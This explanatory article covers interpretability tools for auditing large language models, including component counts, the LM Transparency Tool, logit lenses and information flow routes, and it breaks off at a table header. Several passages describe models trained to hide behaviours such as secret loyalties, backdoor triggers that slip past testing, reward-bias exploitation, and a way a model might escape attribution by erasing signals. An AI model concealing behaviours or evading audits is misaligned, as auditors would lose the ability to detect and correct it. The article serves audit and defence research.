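# Interpretability tools for auditing large language models, and the problem of choosing which components to examine

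## What is there to examine inside a large language model, and how much of it?

Interpretability tools for large language models are programs for inspecting the calculations that turn a prompt into a reply. Some show a person a clickable map of the parts of a model that mattered for one output. Others give lists of active parts to an AI agent investigating the model. Researchers use these tools to learn how models work and, increasingly, to audit them by checking whether a model behaves as its developer intended or whether training has left it with behaviour nobody has noticed.

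In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) presented one of the clickable maps and argued that anyone analysing a large model must first know which parts to inspect, because it may have thousands of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Those counts were about right for the smaller Llama 2 models of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model tested in a large auditing experiment in 2026, has about 2.3 million neurons.

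### One token's path through a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For example, GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number greater than 17. This example follows the model's processing of the last token, "15".

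The model first looks up a vector for the token, a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer of a transformer (the network design behind both the GPT and the Llama models) as two additions:

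x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (the feed-forward block's output)

GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so this happens twelve times.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each position up to the current token, with the weights summing to 1. It then multiplies the vector at each position by a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current token's residual stream. Only attention heads move information between positions. For the model to follow the final "15" with a number above 17, some head has to bring over information about the "17" earlier in the sentence.

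The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It consists of hidden units, which are the model's neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the current vector with a learned pattern and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The number n that comes out is the neuron's activation, and it scales a second learned vector, w. With d neurons, the block adds n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_d·w_d to the stream. (Llama models use a gated variant in which each hidden unit multiplies two such readings together. The way to count the units is the same.)

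After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since every layer only added to the stream, the score for "18" is a sum of terms, one for each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this lets an investigator measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction. The sum is exact only if the investigator treats the rescaling steps between layers as fixed. It also leaves out indirect effects. A head that fetches the "17" early on may add almost nothing directly to the score for "18", even though later components depend on what it fetched. According to Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that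 for the war sentence, attention heads and other early components identified the starting year, and late feed-forward blocks raised the scores of the years after it.

A component is any part of the model that an investigator can examine separately, such as a head, a neuron, a whole feed-forward block or a learned feature. An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a particular input. Activations change with every prompt and token, while the weights stay fixed after training. A learned feature is a direction in the activations that is supposed to stand for one concept. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour, though some definitions are stricter than others. Conmy and colleagues ask that it capture most of the behaviour, while *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines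 it as the minimal set that performs the task. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives a working test by which a connection belongs to the circuit if interfering with it worsens a chosen measure of the behaviour.

### What an audit is for

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a system meets specific requirements, which identifies risks and improves transparency. The requirements may come from a regulation, a certification standard or an ethical principle, and the auditor may work inside or outside the developer's organisation. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adds that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because others still have to understand the information and act on it.

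Interpretability tools matter most for audits that look for behaviour nobody has specified in advance. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call this alignment auditing, which means investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show behaviours such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, then trained them not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then had to identify the behaviour trained into each version.

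What an auditor can do depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Casper and colleagues define white-box access as access to the weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to train the model further. They call partial access between these two grey-box access; an auditor might see only output probabilities or some activations. They put documentation, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. The same labels apply to tools. A black-box tool uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool also reads or changes the internals.

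*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited and requires no theory of how that system works. Casper and colleagues agree that querying a system is useful but argue that it is not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones are relevant, and they miss failures on inputs they don't try. The clearest example is a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger and seems normal to a tester who never types it.

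White-box access offers another way to audit a model, but most methods for using it were developed for the easier task of explaining behaviour that has already been observed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces one strand of the field to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and another to the question of how it solves a general class of problems. Both questions start from a known decision or class of problems. In the standard workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers also start by observing a behaviour. They then collect prompts that reproduce it and choose a number that measures it before looking for the components responsible. For the war sentence, the number is the probability of the years above 17 minus the probability of the rest. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong with a model has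 no such prompts or measure to start from.

### Counting the candidates

The number of heads in a model is its layers times its heads per layer, and the number of neurons is its layers times the hidden width of its feed-forward blocks. Published configurations give the values needed for both. For GPT-2 Small, the documentation page *GPT-2* from Hugging Face, a company that distributes many open models, lists 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a vector width of 768, but leaves the hidden width unset. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on rebuilding the model, explains that an unset hidden width defaults to four times the vector width, or 3,072. The settings for Llama 2 7B are in Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, a copy of the chat version's configuration file. For Llama 3.3 70B, a configuration file on Hugging Face matches the 70B figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*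 (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Attention heads | Layers × hidden width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 80 × 28,672 | 2,293,760 |

The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, or 6.7 million neurons in total. In the Llama 3 models, the attention heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head can match and copy. Each head still computes its own attention weights, so 5,120 remains the natural head count for the 70B model.

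These figures are low because they count each component only once. A component has a separate activation at every token, so an investigator who wants to know where in a prompt a neuron mattered has to treat each position as a separate node. Llama 3.3 70B produces about 229 million neuron activations on a 100-token prompt, and about 301 billion on a prompt that fills its context window of 131,072 tokens.

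The number of connections grows even faster. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small, although their graph treats each feed-forward block as a single node and so has only 144 heads and 12 blocks besides the input and the output. There are so many connections because every component adds its output to the same running vector, the residual stream, so every later component receives the output of every earlier one, whether or not their layers are adjacent. Each head also has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. If the layers are numbered from 0 and the input counts as one source, the heads in layer l have 1 + 13l sources before them and 12 × 3 × (1 + 13l) incoming connections in total. Over twelve layers that comes to 31,320. The feed-forward blocks, which also receive the outputs of the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the output adds 157, for a total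 of 32,491.

Haklay and colleagues also gave each position its own nodes, because a connection can raise a score at one position and lower it at another, so that the two effects cancel when summed across positions. On short sentences of about fifteen tokens, their graph of GPT-2 Small had about 593,000 connections on average. The graph of Llama 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, had 25.7 million. These graphs do not divide feed-forward blocks into neurons. If an investigator examined single neurons in Llama 3.3 70B, each neuron could pass a signal to every neuron in every later layer. With 3,160 pairs of layers and 28,672² pairs of neurons for each, there would be about 2.6 trillion connections, even without separating the positions.

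A circuit is a subset of the connections in such a graph. Each connection is either in or out, so GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections allow 2^32,491 different circuits, a number of almost 9,800 digits. Because no search could cover them all, practical methods score or test connections and build a circuit from the results, rather than comparing whole circuits one by one.

The count changes again if the investigator examines units other than neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and attention heads have the same problem. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a very large set, called a dictionary. Researchers have trained dictionaries with millions of features. A dictionary of one million features for a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B would hold about 122 features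 for each of the 8,192 numbers in the residual stream, and dictionaries of that size for all 80 layers would hold 80 million. Only a small fraction of these would be active on any given token, so the investigator would have fewer features to examine for that token, but the total would not change.

### Why someone has to choose

An auditor who spent one minute on each of the 2,293,760 neurons in Llama 3.3 70B would need 38,229 hours, or about 19 years of full-time work (50 forty-hour weeks a year). At the same pace, the neurons in GPT-2 Small would take 15 weeks and those in Llama 2 7B just under three years. The 80 million features would take 667 years. Only the attention heads are manageable, since all 5,120 in Llama 3.3 70B would take a little over two weeks.

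A minute per neuron is also too short. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps in reverse engineering a network: breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. One minute might be enough for a first guess about what a neuron does, but not to test the guess or study how the neuron interacts with others. A team of twenty could finish the guessing within a year, and software can do some of it, but the auditor would then have 2.3 million short descriptions and still have to decide which to look at.

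Encouragingly, most of the catalogue will be irrelevant to any one question. For the war-sentence task, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections, about 0.2%, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the method started with a known behaviour, prompts that triggered it, and a way to measure each connection's contribution.

An auditor has to choose which component to read and which input to read it on. The second choice is easy to overlook, because someone explaining a known output already has the input. Tufanov and colleagues observe that many heads and neurons are active only in specific cases and "dormant" otherwise, so their tool shows components only where they mattered for a selected prediction. This suits a user who has a prediction to explain, but someone still has to select that prediction. Even with white-box access, an auditor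 needs a prompt unless the method studies only the weights, because activations exist only while the model is processing text. There are even more possible prompts than components. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 different prompts of just ten tokens.

The sparse-autoencoder tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment took activations from one of the 80 layers, layer 50, and kept the 50 strongest features at each token. It used the same 50 generic prompts for every model, although some of the planted behaviours, such as the secret loyalties, may surface only in particular contexts. A feature that would have exposed a loyalty could be missing from the tool's output because other features outranked it, in which case a better ranking would include it. It could also be missing because none of the prompts touched on the relevant country,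 and then no ranking of the activations would help.

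## What do interactive transparency tools offer, and why were they expected to help?

An interactive transparency tool runs a model on a prompt, records the activations and lets the user click through them. Tufanov and colleagues designed the LM Transparency Tool to help users choose what to examine.

### A session with the LM Transparency Tool

The tool opens in a web browser. The user chooses a model, types a prompt or picks a ready-made one, and runs it. The built-in models are GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The smallest OPT model, OPT-125M, has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 Small. In one published example, it completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732.

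The screen then shows a graph. Each token of the prompt has a column of circles, which stand for the states of its residual stream. Each column has two circles per layer, one for the state after the attention heads add their output and one for the state after the feed-forward block does. Green lines between the columns represent attention, and purple squares represent feed-forward blocks. The triangle at the top of each column represents the model's prediction of the next token at that position. When the user clicks a triangle, the graph keeps only the lines and squares that mattered for that prediction. The method comes from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). It works backwards from the prediction and drops every connection whose importance score is below a threshold.

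The user sets the threshold. Lowering it adds lines to the graph, from a few that a person can follow to enough to fill the screen. Tufanov and colleagues offer no rule for setting it. The amount left to read also depends on the prediction. In their example from DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, the graph is wide for some predictions and narrow for others.

Clicking a green line shows which attention head was mostly responsible for that connection and how important the other heads were. For any head, the user can compare two maps. The attention map shows the head's weights, which always sum to 1, even if the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The contribution map shows how much the head brought over from each token, and its values sum to the head's importance at that step. A head with an importance of 2% therefore has a nearly blank contribution map.

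Clicking a purple square lists the neurons that contributed most to that feed-forward block's output. According to Tufanov and colleagues, two earlier tools, Ecco and LM-Debugger, listed the most strongly activated neurons instead. The two rankings differ because each neuron adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 6 and an output vector of length 0.1, while neuron B has an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1.5. A is three times as active, but adds a vector of length 0.6, while B adds one of length 3. The vector's direction probably matters too, because the score Tufanov and colleagues use for whole blocks depends on how close the added vector is to the resulting state, though they give no formula for neurons.

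Another weakness of ranking by activation is that some neurons could rank highly whatever the prompt is about. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) found neurons in GPT models that are active on every run.

### The logit lens

When a user finds an important neuron or state, they see only a list of numbers. The LM Transparency Tool translates these numbers into tokens with the logit lens, a method that reads an intermediate state as if it were the model's final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In 2020, nostalgebraist used it on GPT-2 and found that the intermediate states converge fairly steadily on the model's final answer.

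Let h be a token's residual stream after some layer, and let u₁, u₂, … be what the remaining layers will add. The model's scores for the next token are

scores = N(h + u₁ + u₂ + …) · W

where N is the final rescaling step and W is the matrix that turns a state into one score per token. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

logit lens scores = N(h) · W

W has one column for each token in the vocabulary, so a token scores highly when the rescaled state points in the direction of its column. In GPT-2 Small, W turns the state's 768 numbers into about 50,000 scores. In the LM Transparency Tool, the user clicks a circle to see the top tokens for that state and can choose whether to apply N.

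*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At the word "Tower", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third when it reads the state after layer 20. The sentence continues "is in", so neither would be a sensible next word, and the lens has picked up something about the tower that the model will need a few tokens later.

The same matrix can translate an addition to the stream instead of a whole state. The component promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. In the war example, the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32, which pushes the model towards an end date after 1732. The user can also translate the output of a single head or neuron. A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so the neuron promotes the same tokens whenever its activation is positive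 and suppresses them when it is negative, with a strength that depends on the size of the activation. The tokens that a head promotes change with the text, because the head copies from different tokens.

These readings can mislead. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. To learn whether a model uses what the lens shows, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. PatchLens, a browser tool, lets users do this by dragging an activation from one prompt to another, a technique called activation patching. For example, dragging the state at "Tower" onto the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's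 answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The LM Transparency Tool has no control for activation patching.

The lens also assumes that a middle layer's output is in the format that the last layer reads. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM, another open model, and in OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also so consistently biased towards some tokens that its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the average predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise concludes that the top readings from early layers are hard to trust.

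Tufanov and colleagues interpret feed-forward blocks in two examples, both from OPT-125M. They translate additions to the state rather than whole states, but they use the same matrix and so rely on the same assumption. The war example is fairly safe because it comes from layer 10, which is close to the output. In the other example, neurons in layer 5 suppress the input token. This interpretation needs more caution because layer 5 is in the middle of the model, although they note that the result resembles an earlier finding.

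Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which multiplies the state by a learned matrix A and adds a learned vector b before reading it:

tuned lens scores = N(A·h + b) · W

Each layer has its own A and b, trained so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias. For example, in the model studied in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens showed the machinery that leads from "best" to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, it was readable from layer 3, and a unit in layer 5 read as "opposite".

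*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens in July 2026. The lens uses a matrix that is measured rather than trained. The researchers calculated how a small change to the state at one layer would change the final-layer states at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The averaged matrix J replaces A, and there is no b. A reading therefore lists words that the state tends to make the model say, immediately or later. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score answers during training, the readings included "reward" and "bias", the kind of clue an auditor would want. The lens still gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can name.

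### The argument for the tool

Tufanov and colleagues expected their tool to "greatly support the interpretability community" in research and in practical applications. Their case rests on four premises:

1. For any one prediction, most of a model's components are inactive or irrelevant.
2. A tool can work out cheaply which components are important.
3. The user needs to read only the important ones.
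4. A graphical interface makes it quicker to form and check hypotheses about the model.

They base the claim that most components are irrelevant to a given prediction on earlier studies of heads that follow syntax, heads that repeat earlier patterns and neurons that store facts. They do not report how much of a graph is left at a given threshold, and the wide graphs from DistilGPT2 suggest that this amount varies.

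The claim about speed has the best support. Ferrando and Voita report that their method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, for which Conmy and colleagues had reported 8 minutes using a search based on activation patching. The tool also defers some computation, translating vectors into tokens and scoring the components within a layer only when the user clicks on something.

The assumption that the user can ignore everything else is safer for explaining one prediction than for auditing. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad sample of text instead of a single task. Earlier work had found that one head helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two parts of a year (the model reads 1776 as "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Another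 head, known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among the examples that activated it most. They conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour in general. Someone explaining why a model broke a line at a certain point can ignore what the line-length head does with years, but an auditor predicting the model's behaviour on other prompts cannot assume that a component's role in one prediction is its only role.

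Tufanov and colleagues offer no evidence for the claim about speed. They report no audit and no user study, so they do not show whether people reach correct explanations sooner with the tool than without it.

The paper lists four intended uses: finding components that amplify biases, checking whether a model reasons differently when it behaves well and when it behaves badly, confirming that it solves mathematical tasks by computation rather than from memory, and inspecting its behaviour on factual questions, including when it hallucinates. The paper demonstrates none of these in full, although the war example comes close to testing whether the model computes an answer or recalls it. All four uses start from a prompt that already shows the behaviour. Comparing good and bad behaviour takes at least two prompts, and because the tool draws the graph for one prediction at a time, the user has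 to spot the differences by eye.

The tool also has practical limits. It runs on a single machine, and its makers warn that models needing several might not work. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters, less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B. The example configuration in their paper limits a user's prompt to a length of 100, presumably in characters, though anyone installing the tool can change this. According to the page for the public demo, Facebook Research's *LLM Transparency Tool*, the code has a non-commercial licence, which is an obstacle for a company that audits models for a fee.

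### Tools before and since

Google's Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT, came out in 2020, when many language models were classifiers. *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020) describes how a user can highlight the input words that most affected a prediction, view attention patterns, edit the input to see what changes, and compare two models or two inputs side by side. In one demonstration, a model that rates film reviews as positive or negative gets a review wrong, and the highlighting suggests that the word "laughable" wrongly raised the positive score. This shows the user which part of the input contributed to the error, but not which neurons were involved.

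Ecco (2021) and LM-Debugger (2022) let users look at neurons. In VISIT, Katz and Belinkov then drew a GPT model's whole calculation as an interactive graph of neurons and hidden states. Introducing the LM Transparency Tool, Tufanov and colleagues wrote that no earlier tool could extract the relevant part of a calculation or indicate how important each component was. The claim about importance seems too strong for VISIT, which Katz and Belinkov describe as uncovering each component's contribution to the final prediction. The LM Transparency Tool's clearer advance is removing the parts of the calculation that did not matter.

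The largest of the newer tools, Neuronpedia, is an open-source website that works more like a reference library. It began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Users can now search over 50 million learned features and other vectors by description, or enter a text to see which respond most. They can also steer a model by altering its activations, and draw attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another.

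Neuronpedia grew quickly in 2026. In June, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, using Anthropic's HeadVis interface. In July, Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, with ready-made matrices for 36 models, the largest of which was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In November, it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have no explanation.

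A library this large needs its own way of choosing what to show, and it can't rely on a prediction if the user hasn't picked one. The site's Head Finder ranks heads by scores calculated in advance. Lin and Chanin demonstrate it on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small Alibaba model with 192 heads. To find induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, they sort the heads by how strongly each attends to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared. Luger and colleagues recommend starting with heads that have extreme scores, because these often do something interpretable. This is a good way to find heads that researchers can explain, but an auditor looking for a secret loyalty has no reason to expect the responsible head to stand out on a score for repetition.

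Other new tools try to make the methods easier to use. PatchLens requires no code, but a study with 61 non-experts was inconclusive on whether they learned more from it than from an existing teaching tool. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the graph with a chat window. The user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language. A second language model, Gemma 3 27B, rewrites the question, and a router sends it to whichever of four modules has the most similar description. Two display attention patterns and other activations, one looks up research literature, and one measures bias and toxicity. Gemma then explains the result.

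In one example, the user asks how the model attends to other words when it processes "she". The user gives no sentence, so Gemma generates one about a woman called Maria going to the library. In another example, the user asks whether the model shows gender bias. The system runs the model on a standard set of prompts and finds that its continuations are 35.4% less positive for text about men than for text about women. This answer comes entirely from the model's outputs, so a black-box tool could have given it.

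KnowThyself chooses the tool and the input, so the user does not need to know which to use. If it chooses the wrong tool or an uninformative input, a user without technical knowledge may not notice, since the reply will still include a chart and a fluent explanation. Prasai and colleagues plan to make the routing more precise, but they do not report testing how often the current system chooses well.

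## How can a tool find the important parts of one prediction in a single pass?

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, the method behind the LM Transparency Tool's graphs, needs only one run of the model. It records the activations during that run and calculates from them how much each component added. Activation patching, by contrast, needs a new run for every activation it replaces.

### The graph and the backward search

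In the graph, each token has one node for its starting vector and two nodes per layer, which the tool draws as circles. These two nodes are the token's states after attention and after the feed-forward block. The connections are the operations that carry information from one state to the next. The state after attention receives information from every token up to and including the current one, plus the token's own previous state, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The state after the feed-forward block receives the previous state and the block's output.

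On a fifteen-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has 375 states and 1,800 connections, if all the heads linking the same two states count as one connection. Each component connects only to the next state, which already holds the sum of everything before it. Haklay and colleagues' graph has far more connections because it links every component directly to every later one.

The search runs backwards through this graph:

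1. Start from the final state at the position whose prediction the user wants to explain.
2. Calculate the importance of each connection into that state.
3. Keep the connections whose importance is above a threshold, τ, and the states they come from.
4. Do the same for each of those states, and continue down to the original token vectors.

The remaining parts of the graph form the set of routes. The search examines a state only if an important connection leads out of it, so it excludes most of the graph early when a prediction depends on only a few tokens.

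### Scoring a connection

Every state in the graph is a sum of vectors, so the search has to decide how much each vector contributed to its sum. Ferrando and Voita took their measure from ALTI, a method for scoring input tokens that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced. If y = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ, then

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) ÷ (the sum of all m proximities)

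The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term is important if it is close to the total, and the importances at each state add up to 1.

Suppose a state is the sum of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1). The total is (4, 1), whose length by this measure is 5.

| Term | Distance from (4, 1) | 5 − distance | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2/3 |
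| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| (0, −1) | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In effect, an entry counts in a term's favour when it has the same sign as the total's entry and against it when it has the opposite sign. An entry with the same sign counts for less if it is larger than the total's, and it counts against the term if it is more than twice as large.

For a feed-forward block there are just two terms to score, the previous state and the block's output. Attention takes more work, because all the heads in a layer write to the state at once and each head draws on many tokens. Ferrando and Voita split the output into one term per head and source token:

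attention output = the sum, over every head h and token j, of aₕⱼ · fₕ(xⱼ)

Here aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j, and fₕ(xⱼ) is that token's state after rescaling and multiplication by the head's learned matrix. Treating the weights and rescaling factors as constants makes the split exact apart from fixed bias terms. The method scores each term against the state after attention, then adds up the scores of all heads that link the same two tokens. The score for the current token's connection to itself also includes the importance of the state carried forward.

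This split puts individual heads at a disadvantage. At the fifteenth token of a prompt, each attention step in GPT-2 Small adds up 181 vectors, 180 from the twelve heads and one carried forward. If they all contributed equally, each would have an importance of about 0.55%. The feed-forward block's output is added to only one other vector. Ferrando and Voita say that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than heads for this reason, and they suggest giving the blocks a separate threshold, although they did not try this. The LM Transparency Tool lists a block's neurons only after the search has scored the block as a whole.

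The user's choice of τ matters too. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 and 0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.01 for Llama 2 7B. They also dropped weak head-and-token terms before adding up the heads. If twelve heads each carried 0.5% from the same token, the connection would have an importance of 6%, but τ = 0.04 would remove all twelve terms before they were added. They report that dropping terms before or after adding up the heads made no significant difference in practice.

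Importance is also local, so a connection with an importance of 5% supplied 5% of the next state, which may itself have supplied only 5% of the state after that. A thick line low in the graph can therefore represent a small share of the final state. ALTI carries scores through the whole model, but the routes use only its formula for neighbouring states.

### Components that push the other way

The third term in the example changes the second entry of the total from 2 to 1, but its importance is zero, as it would be for any vector that mostly opposes the sum. A large vector can also score zero if another one cancels it. For example, (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1). The smallest term, (0, 1), gets all the importance, even though removing it would change the total by only 1, while removing (−4, 0) would change it by 4.

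The method can still find some components that suppress an output. It ranks a component by how much of the resulting state its vector makes up, so a feed-forward block that lowers one word's score may still rank highly. Tufanov and colleagues' example of neurons that suppress the input token came from a graph of this kind. The method is most likely to miss components that erase something an earlier layer wrote.

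Auditors have reason to worry about erasure. If a model like those of Sheshadri and colleagues learned to hide a planted behaviour by cancelling an early signal that would have led it to confess, the component responsible could score zero, and no choice of threshold would recover it.

The method also gives each input token a score that is never negative and is the same whichever output token is being explained, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. A user who asks why a model preferred "Mary" to "John" therefore gets the same routes as one who asks why it gave "John" any probability at all.

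### Known circuits in GPT-2 Small

Ferrando and Voita first checked their method on two tasks that others had already studied with activation patching. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Chen and colleagues count 26 heads in the circuit that earlier researchers had found for this task.

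The routes consisted largely of heads from that circuit, but also included several heads outside it that appeared on almost every prompt. To find the heads specific to the task, Ferrando and Voita ran the method on sentences with three different names, none repeated, and subtracted how often each head appeared there from how often it appeared on the original prompts. This removed the generic heads. It also removed heads that attend to the previous token, which belong to the known circuit but mattered equally for both kinds of sentence.

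On the second task, the war sentence, the known heads were again among the most important, along with many others. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had originally found these heads by patching in activations from prompts whose start year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found little difference between the routes for ordinary prompts and those for the 01 prompts, but the greater-than heads became less important when the start year ended in 00. Their explanation is that the model still has to compare numbers after 01, because 00 would be too low, but not after 00.

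They conclude that patching is fragile, since its results depend on a contrast that a person has to choose. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compared importance scores and did not repeat the patching with a different contrast. Patching with 01 had also originally found the heads. The disagreement probably arises because a head that copies the start year is just as active when the year ends in 01 as when it ends in 17. Its importance barely changes, but swapping one activation for the other changes which years the model favours. The routes show how much a head contributed, whereas patching can also detect a change in what it contributed.

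However, choosing a different contrasting input changes the question. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that this input largely defines the task being studied. An advantage of the routes is that a user can start without a contrasting input.

The method's other advantage is speed. It takes 5 seconds, while ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' patching search, takes 8 minutes. This makes it 96 times faster, which Ferrando and Voita round to 100. They took the 8-minute figure from the ACDC paper, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap, but the main reason is that ACDC reruns the model for each connection it tests. Faster approximations to patching now exist, so most researchers no longer face a 96-fold difference in speed when choosing a method.

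### General patterns in Llama 2 7B

Because the method needs neither a contrasting input nor a measure of success, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and recorded the importance of all 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks at each token.

Some heads mattered for almost every prediction. Ferrando and Voita called a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its contribution came from the token just before. Nearly all such heads were by far the most important in their layers. Other heads in the lower layers joined the pieces of long words, and mattered only when the current token was the second or a later piece of a word.

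The pattern of importance also varied with the type of token. Function words such as prepositions formed clear groups by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words mostly overlapped. One cluster contained 826 tokens, 823 of which were the first full stop in a text. The model added almost nothing at these tokens in most layers, and when processing later tokens it used the full stop like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

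The results on specialised text are more useful to an auditor. Ferrando and Voita repeated the measurements on code, arithmetic and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on C4, a dataset of general web text, and different heads mattered for code and for non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one. An auditor who used general web text to choose which heads to examine would have discarded the addition heads.

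Ferrando and Voita examined what the specialised heads write by splitting the heads' learned matrices into separate directions and translating each direction into tokens, as the logit lens does. Code heads promoted tokens such as "return", "Xcode" and "filename", and non-English heads promoted words in several other languages. These tokens fit the kinds of text on which the heads are active. However, Ferrando and Voita did not switch off any of the heads, so the experiment does not establish that Llama 2 needs the addition heads to add.

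### How the routes compare with causal tests

Like a logit-lens reading, proximity to a sum is not a causal test, because a component may supply much of a state that later layers never use. Mueller and colleagues checked the routes against interventions on four tasks. They used each method to select circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and measured how closely the circuit's preference for the right answer matched the full model's. A score of 0 means a perfect match at every size. The last column shows the strongest method overall, a fast approximation to patching that uses gradients.

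| Task and model | Random circuits | Information flow routes | Gradient-based approximation |
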